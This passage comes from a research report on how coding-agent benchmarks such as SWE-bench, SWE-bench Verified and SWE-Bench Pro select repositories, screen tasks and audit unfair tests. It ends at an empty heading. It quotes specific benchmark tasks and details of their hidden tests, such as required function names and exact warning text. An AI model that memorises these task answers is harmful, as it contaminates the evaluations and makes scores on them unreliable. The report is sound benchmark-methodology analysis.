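RepoLaunch loses fewer candidates. Li and colleagues used it to extend SWE-bench-Live to C, C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. They started with 8,100 issues with pull requests, and a language model rejected more than half because their descriptions were unreliable. Of the remaining 3,320, RepoLaunch built 2,698 and obtained usable test results for 2,418. Only 1,077 of those had a suitable fail-to-pass test.

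The last of the three steps eliminated the most pull requests, and the cause seems to be mostly the pull requests themselves. On tasks from existing benchmarks, where people had already confirmed that fail-to-pass tests exist, RepoLaunch kept 91.5% at this stage. Li and colleagues conclude that many ordinary pull requests have no such test, even when they edit test files.

| Dataset | Who builds the environment | One environment per | Candidates | Tasks | Kept |
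|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | People | Release version | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% |
| SWE-rebench | Language model | Release version | about 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Agent, one attempt | Repository | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5% |
| SWE-bench-Live, six language groups | RepoLaunch | Task | 3,320 | 1,077 | 32% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the SWE-bench-Live candidates had already passed a check of their issue text, while SWE-rebench V2 makes that check later and removes 8,300 tasks as a result. Without that step, SWE-rebench V2 would still have kept only about 7%.

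All these methods favour software that is easy to run on one machine. Badertdinov and colleagues say their design works only for projects that fit into a single Docker container, which limits its coverage of systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. Many companies run such systems, and bugs in the connections between services are hard to turn into tasks.

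## Which repositories are worth drawing tasks from?

Most GitHub repositories would make poor test material. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub*, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2014) found that most projects were personal and inactive, and that people also used the site for free storage and web hosting. In *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2017) built programs to identify "engineered" projects, whose developers follow sound practices such as testing and documentation. According to *PHANTOM* (2019), a later paper on the same problem, they processed 1.8 million repositories, and their most accurate program classified only about 24% as engineered.

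Benchmark builders filter repositories before they collect pull requests. Few have time to study thousands of projects, so they rely on repository quality signals, which are measurable features that suggest a project's history will yield good tasks.

### The signals

- Downloads show how often people and programs fetch a package from an index such as PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Jimenez and colleagues reason that a widely used package usually has extensive documentation, clear rules for contributors and working code.
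- Stars are public bookmarks. A GitHub user adds one with a single click, and builders treat a high count as a sign of popularity.
- Forks are copies of a repository under other people's accounts. Outside contributors usually make one before they open a pull request, so many forks suggest that many people work on the code.
- Issues and pull requests are the raw material for tasks. A large number also suggests that users report problems and that somebody deals with them.
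- Recent maintenance suggests that the code still runs on current software.
- Automated testing, or continuous integration, runs a project's tests whenever someone proposes a change. The settings file shows that tests exist and often records how to install the project.
- A successful build is the most direct check. The builders install the latest version and see whether its tests run.
- A licence sets out what others may do with the code. It reveals little about the tests, but builders need permission to copy and share what they use. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, keep their own copy of every repository in case the owner later deletes a base commit.

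### The thresholds

For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues took the 100 most-downloaded PyPI packages of August 2023, found each package's GitHub repository and checked that its licence allowed free use. The benchmark draws on 12 repositories, but their account of the selection gives no rule for narrowing the 100 to 12.

Zhang and colleagues report that their April 2025 search for SWE-bench-Live found 8,577 mainly Python repositories with over 1,000 stars. Requiring more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks and at least 60% Python code left 3,316. Removing the 707 without a valid open-source licence left 2,609. Only 93 of these supplied tasks for the first release.

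*Multi-SWE-bench* selected repositories that were popular, had automated testing and could be built. It also favoured projects that came up often in Google searches for words such as "high-quality" and "well-maintained". That step is hard to repeat because search results change.

For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues set no minimum popularity. They took pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories that were over 75% Python and had a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets others reuse the code with few conditions. They relied on later checks to remove unsuitable projects.

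Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) made almost the opposite choice about licences in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took the benchmark's public code only from projects under the GPL and similar "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The rest is private code that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from startups.

| Benchmark | Popularity | Activity | Language, testing and build | Licence | Repositories with tasks |
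|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Top 100 PyPI packages by downloads | No stated minimum | Python | Allows free use | 12 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Over 1,000 stars and 200 forks | Over 200 issues and pull requests | At least 60% Python | Valid open-source licence | 93 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Over 500 stars | Maintained for at least six months | Seven languages; automated testing; latest version builds and its tests run | No stated rule | 39 |
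| SWE-rebench | No minimum | No stated minimum | Over 75% Python | Permissive | 3,468 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | "Substantial user bases", no number | Actively maintained, no number | Several languages; engineers build each environment | Copyleft, or purchased private code | 41 |

None of the benchmark builders reports an experiment to support their cut-offs. A project with 900 stars is unlikely to differ much from one with 1,100, so the cut-offs are best seen as a way to keep the list of repositories manageable.

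### Do the signals predict good tasks?

Filtering by stars selects serious projects reliably but misses most of them. Munaiah and colleagues tested a rule that counts a project as engineered if it has at least 10 stars. Of the projects that passed, 97% were engineered, but the rule found only 32% of all the engineered projects. Their own best program found 86%, and 82% of its selections were correct. In a collection with 100 engineered projects, the star rule would therefore let in about one unsuitable project and the program about 19.

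The benchmarks require 500 or 1,000 stars, so they must miss at least as many engineered projects as a 10-star threshold does. This doesn't make the tasks worse, since a few dozen repositories are enough for a benchmark. But the tasks come from an unusual group of projects, so scores on them may not carry over to other projects.

Publicity is part of what makes the group unusual. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) surveyed 791 developers and found that three out of four consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Stars can therefore bring in users who report bugs and programmers who fix them, which gives builders some reason to trust star counts. But Borges and Valente also advise project managers that promotion on social media is important, and warn researchers that selecting projects by stars is risky.

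Choosing repositories by stars can bring in unsuitable projects. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), a critique of a well-known study that compared the code quality of programming languages using popular GitHub projects, points out that this method had brought in 17 variants of bitcoin, as well as projects that contained design patterns but no executable code. A benchmark builder would lose the projects without executable code as soon as the tests failed to run. The bitcoin variants could be harder to notice, because each might install and pass its tests while supplying much the same problems as the others.

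People can also buy stars or create them with fake accounts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) presents a program that looks for suspicious patterns in GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024. Fake-star activity rose rapidly in 2024, and most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware. Such repositories are unlikely to have 200 issues and pull requests, so a rule like SWE-bench-Live's should remove them. The other fake stars mostly went to tutorials, software tools, and projects in areas such as AI and blockchain. Some of these could have real code and tests, and a few thousand extra stars might put them above a minimum star count. The promotional effect of fake stars lasted less than two months, so a long record of activity is better evidence than a star count on a single day.

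*The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers not to select projects by stars, because stars measure "some unclear notion of popularity". It opens with typical sentences from published studies, in which researchers assume that stars show popularity and take the top 50 projects in each language. The paper recommends that researchers instead state which population of software they are studying and sample from it. By that standard, a benchmark meant to represent Python software in general should not begin with the most popular packages. The objection is weaker if the aim is only to find problems with reliable tests.

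Counts of merged pull requests can understate a repository's activity. Kalliamvakou and colleagues found that almost 40% of pull requests did not appear as merged even though they were. When maintainers copy a change into the project by hand, GitHub may list the pull request as closed rather than merged. A pipeline that relies on the merged label will find few candidates in such a project, even if the project has good tests.

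Popularity appears to be a weak guide to how many usable tasks a project will supply. All 12 SWE-bench repositories hold widely downloaded packages, but django supplied 50 tasks per 1,000 pull requests, astropy 10, and flask fewer than five. In SWE-bench-Live, under 4% of the repositories that met every threshold supplied a task, while in SWE-rebench, which set no minimum number of stars, the share was about 11%. The two shares are not directly comparable, because SWE-bench-Live accepted only issues created since January 2024 and SWE-rebench went back much further. They do show that most projects drop out after the initial selection, whether or not the builders start with popular ones.

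*Multi-SWE-bench* comes closest to testing these signals. It compares each repository's numbers of stars, forks, issues and pull requests with the share of its tasks that agents resolved. Repositories with higher counts tended to have higher resolve rates, although the rates varied little for one of the three agent systems, and the paper says that high counts don't guarantee high rates. Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret, because agents might do well on popular projects if the issues are clearer and the tests fairer, but also if the bugs are easier or the code was in their training data.

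The language rules may also affect difficulty. *Multi-SWE-bench* measures the mix of languages in a repository by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the code in language i. A project in one language scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.69 if the logarithm is natural. Agents generally resolved more tasks in low-entropy repositories, such as gson, which is almost entirely Java. If the same holds for Python projects, requiring 60% or 75% Python makes a benchmark somewhat easier than a sample of all software would be.

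Nobody appears to have tested the signals directly by building tasks in the same way from popular and obscure projects and having programmers judge how many were clear and fairly graded. SWE-rebench has enough variety for such a test, with tasks from 3,468 repositories. It also includes an automatic rating of each task's tests, but those ratings matched human judgements only 67% of the time in a trial on 413 examples, so people would have to check the tasks.

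Until then, there is a stronger case for choosing repositories by automated testing and a working build than by stars or downloads. The first two directly affect whether the code will install and its tests will run, while stars and downloads are at best indirect evidence of this.

### A few projects supply most of the tasks

Large, busy projects have more pull requests, so they dominate a benchmark unless its builders limit how many tasks come from each project. In SWE-bench, 64% of the tasks come from three projects: django (37%), sympy (17%) and scikit-learn (10%).

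The overall score depends heavily on how well a model knows one web framework, django. In the per-repository results published by Jimenez and colleagues, 52 of Claude 2's 110 successes came from django. Without the django tasks, Claude 2's resolve rate would have been 4.0% instead of 4.8%.

Giving each repository equal weight does not solve the problem. Claude 2 would then have scored 4.7% and the larger SWE-Llama model 4.4%, compared with 4.8% and 4.0% in the published results. The gap between them shrinks by about two thirds, but much of the change comes from flask, which has 11 tasks. SWE-Llama solved one of them and Claude 2 solved none, and that one task adds three quarters of a percentage point to SWE-Llama's average.

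*Multi-SWE-bench* has more than three times as many repositories, but three of them supply 52% of its tasks. Tasks are even more concentrated in some languages.

| Language | Tasks | Largest repository | Its tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 428 | cli, GitHub's command-line tool | 397 | 93% |
| TypeScript | 224 | material-ui, parts for web pages | 174 | 78% |
| JavaScript | 356 | svelte, a web framework | 272 | 76% |
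| C | 128 | ponyc, the compiler for the Pony language | 82 | 64% |
| Rust | 239 | clap, which reads command-line options | 132 | 55% |
| C++ | 129 | json, which reads and writes JSON data | 55 | 43% |
| Java | 128 | jackson-databind, which converts data to and from Java objects | 42 | 33% |

These shares make comparisons between languages doubtful. Agents generally did worst on TypeScript and JavaScript, which *Multi-SWE-bench* attributes to how programs in these languages handle events and operations that overlap in time. But most of the TypeScript tasks come from material-ui, where the human fix changes an average of 331 lines in 12 files, compared with 23 lines in two files for Vue, another TypeScript project in the benchmark. The low TypeScript score may reflect the size of material-ui's changes more than the language itself.

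Deng and colleagues limit each repository to 100 tasks so that a model gains little from being especially good at one project. No repository can supply more than about 5% of the 1,865 tasks, or 14% of the 731 public ones. The 18 private company repositories supply 276 tasks, or about 15 each, which contradicts the paper's statement that every repository contributes at least 50. The results for any one of those companies rest on little evidence.

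Other benchmark builders spread their tasks across more repositories. SWE-bench-Live averages 14 tasks per repository, compared with 191 in SWE-bench, and the 294 SWE-rebench tasks used to compare models come from 169 repositories. Adding repositories can also bring in smaller projects. The average project in SWE-bench-Live has 85,000 lines of Python, while the 12 in SWE-bench average about 320,000 lines, though the two papers count lines somewhat differently. An agent has less code to search in a smaller project, so the more varied tasks may also be easier.

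A benchmark with more repositories does not necessarily cover a wider range of software. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey that now covers 242 studies, found that the early benchmarks concentrate on Python libraries, frameworks and developer tools for data science, machine learning and the web. All 12 SWE-bench projects are software for programmers or scientists. Newer benchmarks include mobile apps and business software, whose users are less likely to describe a bug in terms of the code.

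### Popular projects are also likely training data

Code that is well written, widely copied and free to use attracts both benchmark builders and companies that train language models. Deng and colleagues describe widely used open-source repositories, particularly those with permissive licences, as prime candidates for the web-scale collections on which models train. Eight of the 12 SWE-bench repositories have permissive licences. A model's training data may therefore include the project, and perhaps the fix for the task.

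One response is to keep the popular projects but use only recent issues, as Zhang and colleagues do. The tests should be as good as before, and the fixes cannot be in the training data of earlier models. Those models may still have learned the rest of the code well, however, and the tasks lose their advantage once newer models are trained on them.

Using obscure projects also reduces an agent's familiarity with the code, but the tasks can be worse. Badertdinov and colleagues print in full an example from typedflow, a package in an individual's GitHub account. The issue, titled "The new syntax doesn't work", says little more than that arguments are not accepted correctly and something is wrong with the "life" of cache tables. The hidden test requires the "life" value to equal 1 in a particular case. An agent has to work out from the code what the author meant, with no long discussion or detailed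 manual to help.

SWE-Bench Pro tries to find well-maintained public projects that are not in training data by choosing ones with copyleft licences. Deng and colleagues argue that these licences create legal barriers to using the code in commercial training. But GPL code is as easy to download as any other public code, so it stays out of training data only if companies choose to exclude it, and outsiders can seldom check whether they did. The rule also excludes most of the projects that earlier benchmarks used, including every project in SWE-bench except pylint, the only one with a GPL licence.

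Private code offers better protection because web crawlers cannot reach it. In the September 2025 results for SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business codebases. The models' familiarity with the public projects could also contribute, but the two sets differ in too many ways for the scores to separate these causes. Agents have improved much since then, and Jiang and colleagues cite a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Fable 5.

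Private repositories have no public stars or downloads as a guide to quality, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for mistakes. Deng and colleagues therefore relied largely on people instead. Engineers built the environments by hand, and reviewers checked each fail-to-pass test and dropped those that were too broad or unrelated to the task.

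## How are unclear issues and unfair tests screened out before release?

Running the code can confirm that a test fails before the human fix and passes after it, but not that the issue gives enough information to write a fix, or that the tests would accept a correct fix that differs from the human one. Checking those things requires reading the issue and the tests. Benchmark builders have used both people and language models for this, and some rewrite faulty tasks instead of discarding them.

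### OpenAI's human review

The best-known human review produced SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released in August 2024. OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Its engineers first scored 50 tasks carefully and used them to test and train the reviewers. Three developers then reviewed each task independently. They did not have to know the project beforehand, but they had time to get used to its code.

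OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asks reviewers to imagine they are experienced engineers who have the code and the issue but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They must not follow links in the issue or read the discussion below it, because the benchmark supplies only the issue's main text. They score the issue and the tests from 0 to 3 and explain their scores.

| Score | Is the issue clear enough? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
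|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | Yes, all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | Most would, though some unusual ones might fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and unclear what a successful solution would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions might fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

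Scores of 2 and 3 count as severe. Reviewers also estimate how long the task would take an experienced engineer and note any other major reason to leave it out.

OpenAI used the worst of the three scores on each question, so a single severe score was enough to remove a task. At least one reviewer found the issue too unclear in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. Counting other problems as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4% but only 68.3% of tasks were removed, reviewers must have flagged at least 31% for both faults.

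About 540 tasks were left. To make a set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take over an hour, then picked the rest at random.

### The questions applied to one task

The guide gives `scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520` as an example of a bad task. scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and its `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into tables of word weights. A user noticed that one of its methods accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it and always uses `copy=False`. In the issue, the user links to the two relevant lines and ends by asking whether they have missed something.

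The user describes odd behaviour without requesting a change, so an engineer could make the method obey the setting, remove the setting, or keep it and warn people that it does nothing. Under the guide, the issue scores 2 for clarity.

**Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests?** The maintainers chose the warning. Their test calls the method with `copy=True` and checks for a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard notice that a feature is being phased out. The warning must contain a two-sentence message that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The maintainers agreed on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. An agent that makes the setting work will fail, and so will one that adds the right warning in its own words. Under the guide, the tests score 3.

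**How long would the fix take?** Reviewers estimate this as if someone had already cleared up what the change should do. Adding a warning would then probably take less than 15 minutes, even though the task is nearly impossible without knowing what the maintainers decided.

SWE-bench's automatic checks accepted this task because the test fails on the old code, passes with the human fix and causes no import error.

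OpenAI's example of a good task comes from SymPy. The issue gives a short expression that crashes the function `kernS`, and the test checks that the same expression now gives the right answer. In the published review, both the issue and the tests score 0.

### What did the review remove, and what did it miss?

With its best scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-benchVerified. Some of the gain came from Verified having easier tasks. But when OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, scores were also higher on Verified within each group, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

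The review removed hard tasks more often than easy ones. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 380, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 are in the final 500. That is about 12% of the longer tasks, compared with about 34% of the shorter ones. A larger change has more details that the issue can omit and the tests can require, so a benchmark that accepts only clear issues and fair tests will tend to have small fixes.

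OpenAI acknowledges that using the worst score also removes good tasks. If three reviewers each independently objected to one good task in ten, they would remove 27% of the good tasks.

OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured the reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they trust a set of labels. The reviewers reached 0.41 on the tests and a little over 0.2 on the issues. The share of tasks flagged therefore depends heavily on how the reviewers' scores are combined, and a majority vote would have removed fewer tasks than OpenAI's method did.

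More preparation does not seem to solve this. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers applied the same questions to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Two of them reviewed each task, and the group met weekly to discuss disagreements. Agreement never reached the minimum in any of the seven weeks. Agreement on the tests was lowest in the week they reviewed SQLGlot, a project they did not know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale reviews need people who actively work on each project.

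Reviewers score whether the tests would reject a correct solution, but not whether the tests would accept a wrong one. Reviewers can report tests that accept wrong solutions only under "other issues", so a task with very weak tests could get a perfect score.

The guide also asks reviewers to study the pull request before they score the issue. An issue can seem clearer to someone who knows the answer, so some reviewers may have overlooked gaps that would stop an agent. Whatever the reason, OpenAI later found tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests still reject correct fixes.

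Oliva and colleagues estimate that the screening took skilled reviewers about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per review and four and a half hours per task in the final set. They put the cost of human review at around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks.

### Multi-SWE-bench's human review

ByteDance organised a similar review for *Multi-SWE-bench*, following OpenAI's guidelines. It hired 68 outside reviewers with at least two years' experience in the relevant programming language and gave them an hour of training. Two reviewers scored each task, then compared their answers and agreed on a final score. Another 14 engineers wrote reference answers and checked that the reviews for each language were at least 80% accurate.

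The review reduced 2,456 tasks to 1,632, removing about a third, compared with two thirds in OpenAI's review. Reviewers flagged 72 tasks for a serious problem and scored the rest. Of the scored tasks, 5% had an unclear issue and 28% had inadequate tests. Inadequate tests were most common in JavaScript tasks, at 39%.

ByteDance presents the high scores as evidence that it chose good repositories, but they probably also reflect how it combined reviewers' scores. Under OpenAI's rule, one severe score removes a task even if two other reviewers see no problem. At ByteDance, a reviewer who objected had to persuade a colleague. Applying OpenAI's rule to ByteDance's original scores would show how much this contributes to the difference between the two companies' results.

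Building the benchmark, including its environments, took about a year. At that pace, human reviewers would struggle to keep up with a benchmark that adds new tasks every month.

### Language models as reviewers

SWE-rebench has over 21,000 tasks, too many to have three people review each one. Badertdinov and colleagues instead trained a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the scores from OpenAI's review. Given an issue, the human fix and the tests, the model predicts whether the issue is clear, whether the tests are fair and whether the task would take more than an hour.

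The model agreed with people on 79% of issues. A program that called every issue clear would have scored 80%, because people had judged 329 of the 413 examples in the trial to be clear. The model found only about 17 of the 84 unclear issues. It did better on tests, where it found 42% of the unfair ones, up from 12% before training.

Badertdinov and colleagues publish the ratings with each task and leave users to decide what to remove. The vague typedflow issue, for example, is still in the dataset with a clarity score of 3, the worst on OpenAI's scale. The selection rules for the 294 tasks used to compare models include the difficulty rating but not the other two ratings.

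For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues used three general-purpose models without special training and dropped a task if any of the three rated the issue unclear. This removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks. Before settling on this method, they compared ratings from various models and instructions with the human scores for the same 1,699 tasks. In that comparison, they counted an issue as unclear if at least one of OpenAI's three reviewers had given it a severe score.

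| Model and instructions | Flagged issues that people also found unclear | Unclear issues found |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's questions | 75% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same questions | 83% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same questions | 92% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, questions with added advice | 66% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b, also shown the fix and tests | 83% | 10% |
| Three models, average score | 73% | 31% |
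| Three models, consensus | 88% | 6% |

When one of these models flags an issue, it is usually right, but every version missed most of the unclear issues. This is partly because OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed with each other, so some of the issues counted as missed were ones that two out of three reviewers found acceptable.

The model found fewer of the unclear issues when it was also shown the fix and the tests, perhaps because an issue seems clearer once the answer is known. Badertdinov and colleagues still chose to include the fix and the tests because the model then seldom flags a clear issue by mistake. That makes some sense for a training set, where discarding good tasks wastes data, but a benchmark builder might prefer to discard more good tasks in order to keep fewer bad ones.

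The figures in the last row are consistent with a panel that flags an issue only if all three models find it unclear. The finished pipeline flags an issue if even one model does, which should catch more unclear issues but also discard more clear ones. The paper gives no accuracy figures for that rule.

The three models judge only the issue. A separate step labels other faults, such as tests that require a name missing from the issue, but leaves the tasks in the dataset. The tasks labelled faulty do seem harder to pass. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of those labelled clean and 8% of those labelled faulty, in samples with similar languages and patch sizes.

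Many faults still get through. For *Longtail-SWE*, a newer benchmark from the same team, a stronger model examined 364 tasks in less common programming languages after they had passed the V2 checks. It found at least one fault in 328 of them (90%). In 300, the tests required undocumented names or exact outputs, and in 323 they checked too little.

The model may be too critical. The team compared the verdicts of a panel of three models, including this one, with those of two engineers on 65 other tasks. The panel rejected 49 of the 51 faulty tasks and seven of the 14 good ones. If the single model made mistakes at the same rates, about 87% of the 364 tasks would still be faulty, though 14 good tasks are too few to reliably estimate how often good tasks are rejected.

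The two engineers gave different verdicts on 25 of the 65 tasks before discussing them. After discussion, they rejected 21 of the 25, usually because one had noticed a fault that the other had missed. This supports OpenAI's decision to remove a task after a single objection, even if that also removes some good ones.

Model reviews are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Oliva and colleagues built a system that answers OpenAI's two main questions three times for each task and takes a majority vote. It costs $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, about one twenty-thousandth of their estimate for human review. It was 67% accurate at identifying tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had rejected.

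### Rewriting the problem statement

Instead of discarding a task whose tests need information that isn't in the issue, a builder can add the information. Deng and colleagues did this for all 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. People wrote up to three pieces of text for each one:

- **The problem statement** describes the problem in the style of a GitHub issue. The writers drew on the original issue, pull request and commit messages, and filled in missing information.
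- **The requirements** list the behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, for instance, the requirements give the message.
- **The interface** gives the name, location, inputs and outputs of each public function or class that the human fix adds or changes. The writers include it only where it is needed.

In one example, the original commit message was only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". vCard is a file format for address books. The rewritten issue states that version 4.0 files fail to import, gives steps to reproduce the problem and lists the fields the program should read.

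Another task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to create a web page for every book. The agent must add Google Books as a backup source of book information. The problem statement describes the goal, and the requirements add details that an agent could hardly guess. For example, the list of accepted sources must contain the exact text `google_books`, and if a search returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and skip the result. The interface names functions such as `fetch_google_book` and the file they belong in.

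The same method would repair the scikit-learn task by requiring that using `copy` produce a `DeprecationWarning` and giving the agent the warning's wording. The test would then be fair, but the agent would no longer have to decide how to handle the ignored setting, which was the hardest part of the original issue.

Deng and colleagues ran two models with and without the added requirements and interface, limiting the cost of each attempt. Without the additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the additions prevent the tests from rejecting valid solutions. This is probably part of the explanation, because an agent can't reliably guess a name like `fetch_google_book`. But the additions also specify which files to change and which special cases to handle, so they make the work easier. To separate the two effects,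 someone would have to read the failed solutions and count how many were correct.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

Rewriting cannot fix tests that check too little. The writers base the requirements partly on the tests, so the requirements may also omit cases that the tests don't cover. Deng and colleagues dropped unsuitable tests but left the rest of the projects' tests unchanged. The rewritten text also still contains mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the prompt is misleading or incomplete.

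Deng and colleagues do not report how long the rewriting took or what it cost. Rewriting requires at least as much understanding of the fix and tests as reviewing does, and the writing takes additional time. The detailed instructions also make the tasks less like ordinary bug reports.

For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to write interface descriptions for the functions and classes that the tests use. They also released over 120,000 extra tasks from pull requests that had no linked issue. For these, a model wrote each problem statement from the pull request's description and code.

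A model that sees the code when writing a task statement may reveal too much of it. To test this, Badertdinov and colleagues generated statements for 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro and had a model compare them with the human-written versions. In 117 cases (23%), the generated statement included details of the solution that the human-written one did not, and 12 of those explicitly gave away the solution. They recommend treating these tasks as lower-quality training material.

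### Repairing the tests as well

*Longtail-SWE* uses language models to repair both the problem statement and the tests. One agent attempts the task. A second, the judge, compares the attempt with the issue, the tests and the human fix, and decides whether the first agent made a mistake or the task is at fault. If the task is at fault, a third agent can change the tests or add a clarification below the issue, but it cannot change the human fix. The revised tests must still fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. The process repeats until three different judges accept the task. If the human fix turns out to be wrong, *Longtail-SWE* discards the task.

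An agent's attempt at the task gives the judge evidence that OpenAI's reviewers did not have in 2024. If the agent writes a sensible fix that fails because of a function name, the test is too strict. A wrong fix that passes shows what the tests fail to check. This covers the gap in OpenAI's questions, but only for mistakes that the agent makes.

For 63 tasks, the team repaired the tests but left the problem statement unchanged, so it could grade the same Claude Opus 5.5 solutions against both the original and repaired tests. The share that passed rose from 29% to 67%. Looser tests could also cause such a rise, so the scores alone do not show that the new verdicts are more accurate.

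Repair also saved many tasks that the older method would have discarded. Only 68 of the final benchmark's 202 tasks would have passed the V2 checks. This matters most for languages with few suitable pull requests. In Scala, for example, the number of tasks that installed and had working tests rose from 2 to 78 because the initial screening was more lenient and an agent corrected tests while installing the code.

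The harder tasks needed an average of 4.2 rounds of repair, and every change to the problem statement required new attempts at the task. The judges still missed some faults. The team ran eight model configurations on the 237 harder tasks that all three judges had accepted, then used the results to look for remaining problems. It corrected more tests and problem statements and dropped 35 tasks that it could not repair without changing their intent, leaving 202 in the final set.

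## How often do the tests reject correct solutions?

Some unfair tests get past the screening. In 2026, OpenAI twice had engineers re-examine benchmark tasks that earlier reviewers had approved, and both times they found many that a correct solution could fail. Published figures for the share of such tasks range from 4% to 59%, largely because each group of researchers examined a different selection of tasks. The better estimates for a whole benchmark are 16% to 23% for SWE-bench Verified and 21% to 35% for SWE-Bench Pro.

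### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's first audit, published in February 2026, covers 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI does not say how many successes it counted as consistent, so o3 may have solved some of them fairly often. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, compared with three in the 2024 review, and another team checked every fault they reported.

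The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which demand an implementation detail that the problem statement does not give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Underspecified prompts, which omit behaviour that the tests require | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI's audit gives an example of each of the two main faults.

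### A function name that is not in the issue

The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` concerns pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add a type hint such as `a: str = None` to show that `a` should hold text. A user reported that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

The human author put part of the fix into a new function called `get_annotation`. Near the top of the updated test file is this line:

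```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent could instead put the code that reads the hints in an existing function, or in a new one called `read_type_hint`. Either could put the right label on the diagram. But the line above would raise an `ImportError` because `get_annotation` doesn't exist, and the agent would fail before any test in the file ran.

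The import-error rule that Jimenez and colleagues applied should have removed this task, because the old pylint code has no `get_annotation` either. None of the three people who reviewed the task for OpenAI in 2024 can have given the tests a severe score, so they missed the problem too.

No published source explains why the automatic check let the task through. The setting that hides error details in some repositories' logs may be the cause, but nobody has confirmed that it applied here.

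### Three issues in the tests, one in the prompt

In `sympy__sympy-18199`, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution. According to the issue, the function misses this solution, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for example, doesn't include 0 in its answers as it should.

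An agent can fix this by checking whether p divides a and, if so, including 0. However, the pull request's description contains the lines "Fixes #17373", "Fixes #17377" and "Fixes #18212", and a note that the function now supports composite moduli, meaning non-prime values of p. Supporting these takes considerably more work. For instance, to solve x² ≡ 1 (mod 15), a program can solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5, which gives two roots each, and then combine them into the four answers 1, 4, 11 and 14.

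The problem statement contains only issue 18212, but the tests also cover two other issues. OpenAI reports that its models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

This also conflicts with the published procedure, since SWE-bench's script should have found all three links and joined the issues' texts. No source explains this failure either. Only the last of the three issues was kept. This is a guess, but the script may have stored one number per keyword, so that each "Fixes" overwrote the one before.

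In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared all 500 Verified tasks with their original pull requests and discussions, and found the same problem elsewhere in the benchmark. In 12 tasks, the pull request resolves several issues but the problem statement gives only one. Adding the missing issue texts would be an easy fix, but it would make the tasks longer and probably harder.

### From 138 tasks to all 500

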